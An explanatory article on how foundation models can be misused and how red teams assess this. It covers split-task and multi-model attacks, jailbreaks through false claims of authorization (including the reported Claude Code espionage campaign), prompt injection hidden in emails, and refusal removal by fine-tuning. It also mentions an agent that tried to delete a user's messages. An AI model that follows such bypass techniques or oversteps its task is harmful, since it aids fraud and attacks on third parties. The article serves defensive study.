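# Security Roles for Foundation Models: Evaluating How Large Pretrained Models Could Be Misused

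## Foundation models and the people who use them downstream

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models, as are many systems that generate images, video or computer code. The same model can draft a cover letter, summarise a medical record or write a fraudulent email, so its developer cannot determine in advance what people will do with it. Companies, governments and independent testers now employ people to find out how a model could help someone cause harm after release, and to check whether safeguards against that harm work.

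Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey by more than 100 people at Stanford University. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it hid the fact that these models are unfinished and serve as a base on which other people build. Downstream use is anything those people do with the model, whether they are customers, other developers or members of the public. Any defect in the base model passes to whatever they build.

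### Building a model and giving others access

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples and have it predict a hidden part of each one, such as the next word of a sentence. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model for a small fraction of what it cost to make.

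Developers do not program a model's abilities by hand, and some of those abilities surprise them. GPT-3 could perform a new task from a short description in the prompt, although Bommasani and colleagues noted that OpenAI had neither trained it to do this nor anticipated it. This makes the potential for misuse harder to assess, because testers cannot infer a model's abilities from its design and have to try it out.

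Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. A medical company might fine-tune a model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape how a model behaves. People rate the model's answers, and training then favours answers like those they rated highly. This teaches a chatbot to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, though someone else with access to the weights can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals.

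Developers give outsiders access in two main ways. With an application programming interface (API), a customer's software sends requests to a model running on computers the developer controls or rents, and receives the answers. The customer never holds the weights, and the developer can record or block requests, close accounts, or replace the model for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. The developer cannot monitor this use or recall the copies. Some companies instead offer a model only inside their own app, and some let API customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

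People usually interact with a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web search. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, a memory or control of a computer. Tools change what a tester must look for, because an agent can send an email or run a program itself, while a chatbot's harmful answer still needs a person to act on it.

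### One model, four parties

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) divides the people around a model into a developer, a deployer who adapts the model for a particular purpose, a user, and a third party, the "recipient," who feels the effects without helping to produce them.

In a hypothetical case, an airline buys API access to a foundation model and builds an assistant that can read bookings and send email. One user tries to make the assistant email other passengers in the airline's name and ask them to confirm their card details.

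The developer knows the most about the model. It chose the training data, holds the weights and has the test results, and it can retrain the model, add filters or cut off the airline's access. It sees the requests that arrive under the airline's account, but it may not know who typed them and does not see what happens to the answers. The airline can see the user's account, the whole conversation and every email the assistant sends. It can rewrite the assistant's instructions, take away the email tool or make an employee approve each message. It cannot inspect the weights, and a model update from the developer may change the assistant's behaviour even if the airline has changed nothing. The user sees only the conversation, but can rephrase a refused request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or carry the output to another tool. The passenger who receives the email sees a polite message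 from an airline, can do nothing about it except complain, and may never learn that a model was involved.

Each party can usually see and control only the components it manages itself, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that a law that puts the whole burden on one party makes that party answer for things it can neither know about nor control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which examines the European Union's AI Act, adds that some risks still belong with the model's developer. If a model will produce prohibited content, one fix to the model is more reliable than separate fixes by every company that builds on it. The two positions are compatible if each party's duties match what it can control, which varies from case to case. A single company often fills several roles. OpenAI is a research laboratory,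 a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes, so it can see both ends of a ChatGPT conversation but would see only half of one held through the airline. When others download a model's weights, the developer cannot see how they use it.

Testers face the same difficulty. A developer's test before release cannot cover an email tool that the airline adds a year later, and a test of the airline's assistant reveals little about what the next customer will build. Bommasani and colleagues admitted that it is easier to reason about a specific system with specific users than about a model that anyone might adapt. They proposed that developers measure models on a representative set of likely downstream uses and publish the results, much as suppliers of metals and plastics publish data sheets. They also found no mechanism for passing complaints made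 to a deployer back to the developer.

Developers and deployers can place safeguards at several points along the chain:

- Data filtering takes dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model is less likely to learn from it.
- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests.
- Adversarial training exposes the model to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should have blocked, and trains it to resist them.
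- Unlearning tries to suppress one particular ability, such as knowledge of biological weapons, in a model that already has it.
- Filters scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones.
- Monitoring looks for signs of abuse in how people use a model, so that the company can close their accounts.
- Sandboxing confines an agent to an environment where its actions can do little damage.
- Human approval makes a person confirm an agent's risky steps before it takes them.
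- Restricted access limits who may use a model, or which of its functions they may use.
- Watermarks and similar marks help investigators trace a text or image back to the model that made it.

All of these safeguards can fail. Filters miss some of what they should block, and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. Developers therefore combine several so that one can catch what another lets through, a strategy they call defence in depth.

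### Where red teams came from

People who test safeguards often work as a red team, a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses before real adversaries do. The practice comes from American military planning in the early 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the armed forces in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had a red team and a blue team examine which contractor should get the contract for an experimental aircraft. Another early exercise simulated the negotiation of an arms control treaty.

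Computer security later adopted the idea. An organisation employs or hires a red team to break into its networks and report how it got in, while a blue team defends them. This goes further than a penetration test, in which the defenders know that the testers are coming. A red team arrives unannounced and may deceive employees as well as attack machines, within written rules of engagement that put some targets off limits. Companies such as Microsoft eventually formed red teams for AI. These teams also play the adversary, but someone attacking a foundation model does not have to break in as a network intruder does, because anyone with an account can query the model.

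### The first assessments of misuse

The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 has a section on misuse. In it, OpenAI's researchers wrote that malicious uses are hard to foresee because they often put a model in a very different setting from the one its makers intended. The researchers borrowed a procedure from security risk assessment, which involves identifying threats and their possible impacts, estimating how likely they are, and treating risk as a combination of likelihood and impact.

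"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, begins its discussion of misuse with possible uses, including misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays and the abuse of legal and governmental processes. These all need people who can write well enough, and a model that writes well removes that need.

They then asked who was likely to misuse the model. For attackers of low or middling skill, they monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. They found much discussion of misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2, the previous model, in 2019, but it rose and fell with media coverage, and they saw few experiments and no successful deployments afterwards. Well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones, do not discuss their operations openly, so the researchers consulted professional threat analysts, who had noticed no change.

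If a disinformation bot writes coherent posts 99% of the time, someone must still read every post to catch the other 1%, and that labor limits how far the operation can grow.

This evidence was thin because forum chatter is a weak guide to what competent criminals do, and analysts can only report what they have detected. OpenAI's researchers called the threat from less skilled attackers "not immediate" but expected more reliable models to change that. Their expectation proved correct. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using such systems in their operations.

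A year after the GPT-3 paper, a survey by Bommasani and colleagues defined misuse as using a model as its makers intended, for example to generate language, but deliberately to cause harm. They distinguished this from inequity, where a model harms people without anyone meaning it to, and from security, where an attacker exploits a vulnerability or an ability that nobody intended the model to have. Later writers have drawn these boundaries differently, and they were already blurred in 2021. For example, the survey's security chapter discusses CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. OpenAI's documentation ruled out using it for facial recognition, but CLIP had learned enough about faces that someone could repurpose it for that without exploiting a vulnerability.

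The survey's misuse chapter deals mainly with propaganda and harassment. A Russian influence operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and a later campaign paid American freelancers $75 to $200 an article. According to the chapter, a propagandist with a foundation model could replace most of the writers with a few editors who correct the model's mistakes. Tailoring messages to different audiences would also take less time and money. Russian posts urging the United States to leave Syria had one version for Black Lives Matter activists and another for Texas secessionists, both written by hand. The chapter's forecast is based on these costs. The survey contains no experiment comparing propagandists with and without a model, and without one nobody could tell how large the effect would be.

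### Guarding the model, guarding everyone else

Around the same time, other people were calling for a different kind of security work in AI, aimed at preventing theft. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) argues that if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, looks strategically valuable, states will try to hack the laboratories building it and their suppliers. A less careful group could then end up with the most powerful systems. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim worked on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI.

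In their post, Ladish and Heim stressed how much there is to defend. GPT-3's paper had 31 authors, each presumably with a laptop and some access to the model, and the Linux kernel, one software component among many, has over 20 million lines of code. People are usually even more vulnerable than the technology. In 2020, hackers manipulated a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials, then took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The post recommends standard security measures, including strong authentication, background checks and staff training, but barely addresses what a customer with a valid account might do.

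Protecting a model is different from protecting other people from its use. The staff who protect a model try to keep outsiders from reaching its weights, while the staff who assess misuse assume that the user has authorized access and ask how that person could use the model to harm others. A company could keep its weights from every intelligence service and still, through its API, help write the email that the airline's passengers receive.

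The second job still depends on the first. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk given two years after the post, Ladish (2024) reported that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people, but guessed that most laboratories still could not hold off even a moderately resourced attack by a state. A thief who has the weights can remove the trained refusals and run the model outside the developer's filters and monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known publicly confirmed thefts of weights as of December 2025. Any safety assessment that relies on filters and account bans would not apply to a stolen copy.

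## What counts as misuse

Testers have to decide which uses count as misuse before they can assess how an authorised user might harm others with a model. Misuse is any use of a model that causes or risks harm its developer forbids, whether or not the user means harm. This definition is broader than the one in Bommasani and colleagues' survey because it also covers people who break a developer's rules out of carelessness or convenience. Malicious use is misuse by someone who intends the harm.

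Some harm involves no misuse at all. The airline's assistant could play a part in at least five kinds of harm:

- Malicious use: a user makes the assistant email other passengers in the airline's name to collect their card details.
- Misuse without malice: a passenger who wants to return a lost phone talks the assistant into revealing a stranger's address. The passenger means well, but the developer forbids exposing personal data.
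- Accident: an employee loads last year's timetable, and the assistant faithfully reads out the wrong departure time.
- Misbehaviour by the model: a passenger asks to change seats, and the assistant cancels the booking.
- An attack on an innocent user: a stranger hides instructions in an email. When a passenger asks the assistant to summarise it, the assistant forwards the passenger's bookings to the stranger.

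In its content filter documentation, Microsoft distinguishes "user prompt attacks", where the user tries to make a model break its rules, from "indirect attacks", where a third party plants instructions in a document the model processes. The difference matters when a company decides whose account to close. If a stranger's hidden instructions made the assistant leak bookings, the leak would appear in the passenger's session, and banning the passenger would punish the victim.

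Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, uses "safety" for cases where nobody is malicious and "security" for cases where somebody is. One of his safety cases is an AI agent that tried to delete all of a Meta employee's messages. He concedes that the distinction can be unclear. A user who doesn't know a limit exists may ask for something the designers meant to block. Models also refuse some harmless requests, so honest users learn to push back with lines such as "I will get fired if you don't help", which a jailbreaker might also type.

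Broad classifications can easily overlook well-meaning rule-breakers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The passenger with the lost phone is not malicious, and "malfunction" only partly describes the case because the harm began with a person's request.

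### Whose intention?

"Intended" and "unintended" misuse can refer to the intentions of three different people, but most often they refer to the user's. A fraudster means harm, while a student who hands in a chatbot's essay usually does not, even if the developer forbids cheating. The user's aim affects how the developer should respond, since a warning may be enough for the student.

The phrase can also concern what the model's developer foresaw. OpenAI listed phishing as a possible misuse of GPT-3 in 2020, so a phishing email written with a later model is malicious but not unforeseen. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that testers must name a malicious use before they can measure how likely it is, and that a general-purpose model has almost endless malicious uses. They suggest compiling a list from experts, past incidents, published risk classifications, policymakers'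 concerns and threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might attack and how.

A third meaning concerns downstream developers, the companies or people who adapt the model. They may weaken a safeguard on purpose. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that defences which check training examples or requests one at a time cannot reliably stop customers from using the model developer's own fine-tuning service to get around its safeguards. Open-weight models can be fine-tuned without that service, and Rescorla notes that versions without refusals are already widely available. Downstream developers can also weaken refusals without knowing it, by fine-tuning on harmless data.

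These intentions vary independently. A downstream developer might strip the refusals from an open-weight model to write test material for a filter, then publish the modified model, and a stranger might use it for fraud. The downstream developer knowingly weakened the safeguard but meant no harm, the stranger meant harm, and the original developer may have predicted all of this. A tester who writes "unintended misuse" in a report should therefore say whose intention they mean.

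### One request, two senders

Whether a use of a model counts as misuse can depend on permissions that appear in neither the request nor the answer. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with the client's permission, to find its weaknesses. Suppose a penetration tester and a criminal use the same words to ask a model for a script that checks a server for a known flaw, and both get the same script. The criminal's request is malicious use, but the tester's is not misuse as long as the developer allows authorised testing. If the tester then runs the script on a server that the client had placed off limits, that is misuse, even if the motive is good.

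A tester can tell the model that they have permission, but a criminal can falsely claim the same thing. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, and it believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers told the model that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing. They also divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent, and they broke into a few of their targets.

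OpenAI's investigators use the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, changing a piece of code or building a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests the model refused. The developer asked instead for components that were not malicious in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups partly because their operators posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. A model answering one coding question would not have had that evidence, because it came from outside the conversations.

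### A harmful project in harmless pieces

Attackers can also divide a project among several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weaker open models that usually complied but often lacked the skill. The strong model did the difficult but harmless part, which required no jailbreak, and the weak model did the easy but harmful part.

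In one experiment, the researchers aimed to produce programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming questions, with three possible flaws for each, and had GPT-4 judge whether each program met both criteria. Other experiments covered hacking scripts and nude images. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Task and models | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Both together |
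|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed program: Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed program: Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed program: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking script: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Nude image in an unrealistic setting: Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |

The jump from about 2% to 43% is the largest in the programming experiment; the gain with Mixtral was only six points. Splitting the task does not explain the jump by itself, because Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3.3% of the time when it handled both parts. Another model generated the programming questions and no security professional checked the programs, which weakens the evidence. Jones and colleagues also did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have worked better than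 using a second model.

Their setup assumes that combining the models matters because the attacker lacks the skill to write the flawed program, or wants to automate the work and produce thousands of programs. Someone who could already write the program would gain only speed from either model.

Under the definition used here, the whole project is malicious use of both models, because use includes what people do with the answers. Every answer from the strong model complied with its developer's rules, so the misuse happened even though the developer's safeguards worked. A team that tests one model at a time can miss such misuse. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination and repeating the tests after release, because each new model creates new combinations.

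Later work has extended the finding. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, a 2025 benchmark of defences against split-up tasks, attackers gained more from splitting difficult biology questions than from splitting questions about cyberattacks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the idea to agents, with 253 harmful tasks that break down into an average of six steps each. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the two models on dangerous chemistry tasks.

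Real attackers combine models too, though public reports give only examples, not how often this happens. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware. Their users had also asked ChatGPT what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different points in one operation.

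### Harmful text in an innocent task

Sometimes the user supplies harmful material and asks for an ordinary task, such as translating it. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, argue that a model should stop when it encounters such material, as a conscientious human translator would. They cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse texts that could harm the public, and the case of a man whose conviction for supporting al-Qaeda rested partly on his translations.

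To test how models behave, the researchers had an uncensored model write answers to harmful questions and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. These texts covered ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence. The researchers combined each text with each of nine harmless tasks and gave every combination to nine models, collecting 12,213 responses from each model. The same classifier then labelled the responses. In an earlier trial on human-labelled samples, it was right about 80% of the time.

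Translation led to harmful output most often, in 51% of cases on average. Summarising did so in 40% and polishing the text in 32%. Writing new posts on the text's topic, which forces a model to rely on what it learned in training, did so in 7%. Models differed even more than tasks. Averaged over the nine tasks, the rate was 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 39% for Gemini 3 Pro, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 4% for the small Llama 3 model. The older GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-5.2, with a rate of 22%.

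Most of the models could recognise the harmful material when prompted to check for it. In a smaller test with 94 hateful texts, the researchers asked six models to do a safety check before translating. Harmful responses fell below 5% for five models, and from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

It is harder to say how much of this was misuse. The classifier examined only the text of the response, not who requested it, so a faithful French translation of a hateful speech counts as harmful output whether it goes to a propagandist, a court or a historian. Developers' own rules also differ from the researchers' standard. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow its models to transform restricted material that a user provides, such as hazardous information, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The exception is sexual content involving minors, a category Chu and colleagues left out. Their example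 is a request to translate instructions for a nuclear bomb, which a model following OpenAI's rules might well fulfil. Their percentages therefore measure how often models process harmful text, and the share that is misuse could be much smaller.

Still, the translation can do damage, even though the harmful ideas come almost entirely from the user. Chu and colleagues give the example of a text on how to bully people, which reaches new readers once a model translates it into French.

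### Harm without an adversary

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had been negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

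The Air Canada case does not count as misuse, because Moffatt asked the kind of question the chatbot was meant to answer and no third party had tampered with it. The harm came from a wrong answer and from Air Canada's failure to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The chatbot may not have used a foundation model, since Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked and the conversation took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the case would be classified the same way if it had.

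A red team looking for ways to abuse the chatbot could easily have missed this fault. An employee who asked it ordinary questions and compared the answers with the airline's policy would have been more likely to find it, without needing to know anything about the customer.

### Can a model tell good use from bad?

Misuse is different, because the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, built a general argument on this point:

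1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on where and how someone uses it.
2. Refusing every request that could lead to harm would block too many legitimate uses, so a model would have to tell the good requests from the bad ones.
3. It cannot do so, because the model lacks the necessary context and an attacker can withhold it.
4. Developers therefore cannot prevent most misuse by changing the model, and the main defences must lie elsewhere.

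Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and that a document needs attention. The malicious part is the attachment or linked page, not the text, and the attacker never has to show it to the model. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, including marketing. Defenders can check attachments and links with email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to concentrate on measures like these.

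Critics of the first premise usually reply that some help is dangerous in nearly any context. OpenAI holds that its models should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, whoever asks. In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should set hard limits on some model behaviour, separately from training the model to respond to context and preferences, and that these limits should hold even against determined attackers. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) responded directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

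Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted exceptions, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. People still disagree about how much serious harm falls under such exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor did not count biological weapons among them. They argued that the information was already online, that the hard steps were obtaining materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result, and that most questions along the way would concern biology in general. Their argument is about what models could add in 2024, and it weakens if later models can help with the hard steps.

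The second premise depends on how much legitimate use a refusal blocks, and the essay's correction shows how much that varies. The first version listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader objected that a model cannot know whether the subject consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. The authors agreed, and added that many developers do exactly that because the loss is bearable, whereas the loss from refusing all emails would not be. Developers can also choose something milder than refusal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switches to a less capable model after some biology questions, and Anthropic has since changed the safeguard so that this happens to far fewer users. Because a developer can accept some lost use in one dangerous field without giving up the rest, the premise is sound for email but much weaker for bombs.

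*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* challenges the third premise by proposing that developers collect the missing context themselves. The 2025 paper notes that many safety systems guess a user's situation from the text of the request, where an attacker can lie about it. A confirmed university post or an identity check is harder to fake, and a verified researcher could receive an answer that the system withholds from an anonymous user.

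Companies can also judge an account by its history. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider this far easier than judging single requests, since an account may have sent hundreds of requests and investigators may be able to match them to a real attack. OpenAI likewise looks for patterns of behaviour. Agents leave more evidence. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude Code carried out 80–90% of the work, including sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value, so its logs contained far more evidence than a request for one email would. These replies show that a developer can often tell good use from bad, but they do not refute the narrower claim about the model, because the identity checks and account reviews take place outside it.

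Reviewing accounts also has a limit, which Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved mathematically in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose a harmful project needs three answers, each harmless alone, and three accounts each request one. The accounts might belong to three honest people, or to one attacker who will combine the answers. If the service sees the same requests in the same order from the same apparently unrelated accounts in both cases, any rule for blocking requests must treat the two cases alike. Understanding every request perfectly would not help, because the cases differ in who receives the answers.

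A monitor's effectiveness then depends on which accounts honest customers use for such requests. If they use established accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the monitor can apply stricter rules to new accounts and block few honest people. But that advantage disappears once the attacker can try again after a block. For any fixed low rate of wrongly blocked requests, the attacker is almost certain to succeed with enough attempts.

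Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same work. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much. On types of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

The proof does not cover an attacker whose accounts the service can link. Sun and colleagues list reliable identity checks and a cost for opening new accounts among the possible remedies. These would also make honest customers pay more or give up some privacy. Someone running an open-weight model at home needs no account, so neither remedy would affect them.

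## How the work differs from traditional cybersecurity

Security staff traditionally protect three properties of a computer system: confidentiality (only authorised people can read its information), integrity (nobody can alter its data or programs without permission) and availability (authorised people can use it). *Building Trust* (2024) applies these properties to AI by defining a security vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to damage any of them in a component. A model loses confidentiality when it gives out information that, according to its documentation, it should withhold. It loses integrity when an attacker poisons it or tampers with its data, and availability when an attacker overwhelms it so that it stops answering.

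Suppose a criminal with a paid account asks a chatbot for a phone script that will persuade elderly people to move their savings into a "safe" account, and the chatbot writes one. The script reveals no confidential information, the criminal has not altered the model or its data, and every other customer can still use the service. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact, yet people may lose their savings.

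Some writers stretch the traditional properties to cover such cases. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes protection from "unauthorized use" in its definition of AI security, and the criminal's request would qualify if breaking a developer's rules makes a use unauthorised. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) suggests studying the integrity of the safeguard itself. On that view, a jailbreak is a breach whatever the model then writes. This helps explain why testers so often ask models how to build a bomb. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points out that related information is on Wikipedia, but an answer still shows that the safeguard is brittle. The integrity argument applies only when an attacker defeats a safeguard. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, strong models contributed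 to harmful projects without any jailbreak, so no safeguard had lost its integrity.

### A server flaw and a scam script

In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cite a 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular program for running websites. An attacker could take total control of a server by changing one or a few bytes of the data it received. The table compares that flaw with an invented example of what a misuse tester might report about the scam script.

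| | NGINX flaw | Scam script (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker does | Sends the server slightly altered data | Asks for the script, meets a refusal, then says it is for a fraud-awareness course |
| What needs protection | The server and the data on it | The savings of people who might get the call |
| Adversary | An outsider with no right to control the server | A customer with a valid account |
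| Flaw | A mistake in the code | A learned tendency to accept the story about the course |
| How to reproduce it | Send the same data to the same version | Repeat the request; the model complied in 12 of 20 attempts |
| Fix | Install a corrected version | Retrain the model, add a filter or monitor accounts, at some cost to real course instructors |
| Who is harmed | The server's owner and users | Strangers who may never have used the model |

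Sinha, Grimes and colleagues write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that traditional red teams worry mainly about harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. The organisation at risk usually owns the system and can pay to repair it. In the scam case, the developer would pay for the repair while strangers lose their savings, so a tester may have to persuade a company to spend money on people who are not its customers. Conventional software can also hurt bystanders, though. Spring and Bawa give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s.

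Passwords and network barriers, which security teams use to keep intruders out, do not stop the scammer, who has a valid account.

Common software vulnerabilities come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to check incoming data, and an engineer can often point to the faulty line. A model's behaviour comes from training, and Sinha and colleagues note that testers often cannot explain why a particular failure happened. Testers also have to decide whether the scam script was a failure at all. If the developer wants to help people who teach fraud awareness, the model may have responded correctly to 19 customers and wrongly to the twentieth.

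Results are also harder to reproduce. A model may answer the same text differently each time, so Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, advises testers to log everything and retry each attack. Spring and Bawa reply that ordinary software can be just as erratic. The Therac-25 had a race condition, an error in which a program carries out operations in the wrong order, and such errors are often hard to reproduce. The difference is one of degree, since inconsistent results are normal for chatbots but only occasional in most software.

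### The case for a single field

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers target the weakest part of a product, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it. A thief who wants the airline passengers' card details might trick the assistant into emailing them, or might steal an employee's password instead. A red team is defined by imitating real adversaries, so it needs to test both the model and the software around it.

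To show how far apart the two groups have grown, the paper draws on an earlier review by most of the same researchers, which covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Sinha and colleagues compared the papers by the stages of an engagement that they mentioned. All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported any of these four stages:

- pre-engagement, in which the team and its client agree on aims and rules
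- scanning the target
- analysing its vulnerabilities
- exploiting conventional software.

The cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better, but none described an attack on an AI component. *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, security vendor Adversa AI's summary of the review, adds that 93 of the AI studies tested only prompts given directly to the model.

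These counts describe publications, which can differ considerably from what teams do at work. Companies keep much of their testing private, and an academic who publishes a new jailbreak has no client to agree rules with. Every paper on AI red teaming involved an attack on an AI component, which is to be expected. The absence of AI from the cyber papers is more informative, but practice has been changing. Spring and Bawa report that partners had begun asking CISA for penetration tests of language models, and by 2026 Van Tuyl's security firm, SpecterOps, was testing systems built around them.

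Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams write down a specific threat model based on evidence about real attackers and agree on rules of engagement before they start. They also want AI red teams to maintain shared tools comparable to Metasploit and Kali Linux, which gather many attack programs in one place. Much AI red teaming relies on unmaintained research code. They recommend that cyber red teams learn to test systems whose answers vary and to search for rare failures. When an engagement covers weapons or psychological harm, these teams should bring in chemists, virologists or psychologists, and protect their own staff from disturbing material.

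Requiring a realistic threat model would change much of misuse testing. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search. Someone testing the scam script would have to ask whether scammers already have good scripts before rating the finding as serious.

Spring and Bawa make a similar case for testing in general. Engineers have spent more than four decades developing methods to check whether software is safe and fit for its purpose, including ways to handle unexpected conditions. Automatic brakes, for example, must cope with slick roads and pedestrians who step out without warning. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide in advance how every program will behave. They conclude that testing AI requires some adaptation but not a drastically different approach.

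The braking example supports the point about unpredictability, but it leaves out a difficulty in testing for misuse. Engineers agree that a car should stop before it hits a pedestrian, so they can tell whether the car passed a test. Misuse testers have no comparable agreement on who should get a scam script.

Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations at Microsoft's AI Red Team, also sees continuity. She said on Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the industry is extending security to include AI rather than creating a new field, and that many of the problems her team discusses are traditional vulnerabilities. But this branch of security has already changed a great deal. Her team also tests models for dangerous capabilities, and she traces her own interest in the work to cognitive neuroscience, which helped her understand how to manipulate a chatbot.

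### Flaws that nobody can patch

Developers can often remove a conventional vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied them in image classifiers for over a decade but, according to Sinha and colleagues, have made little progress.

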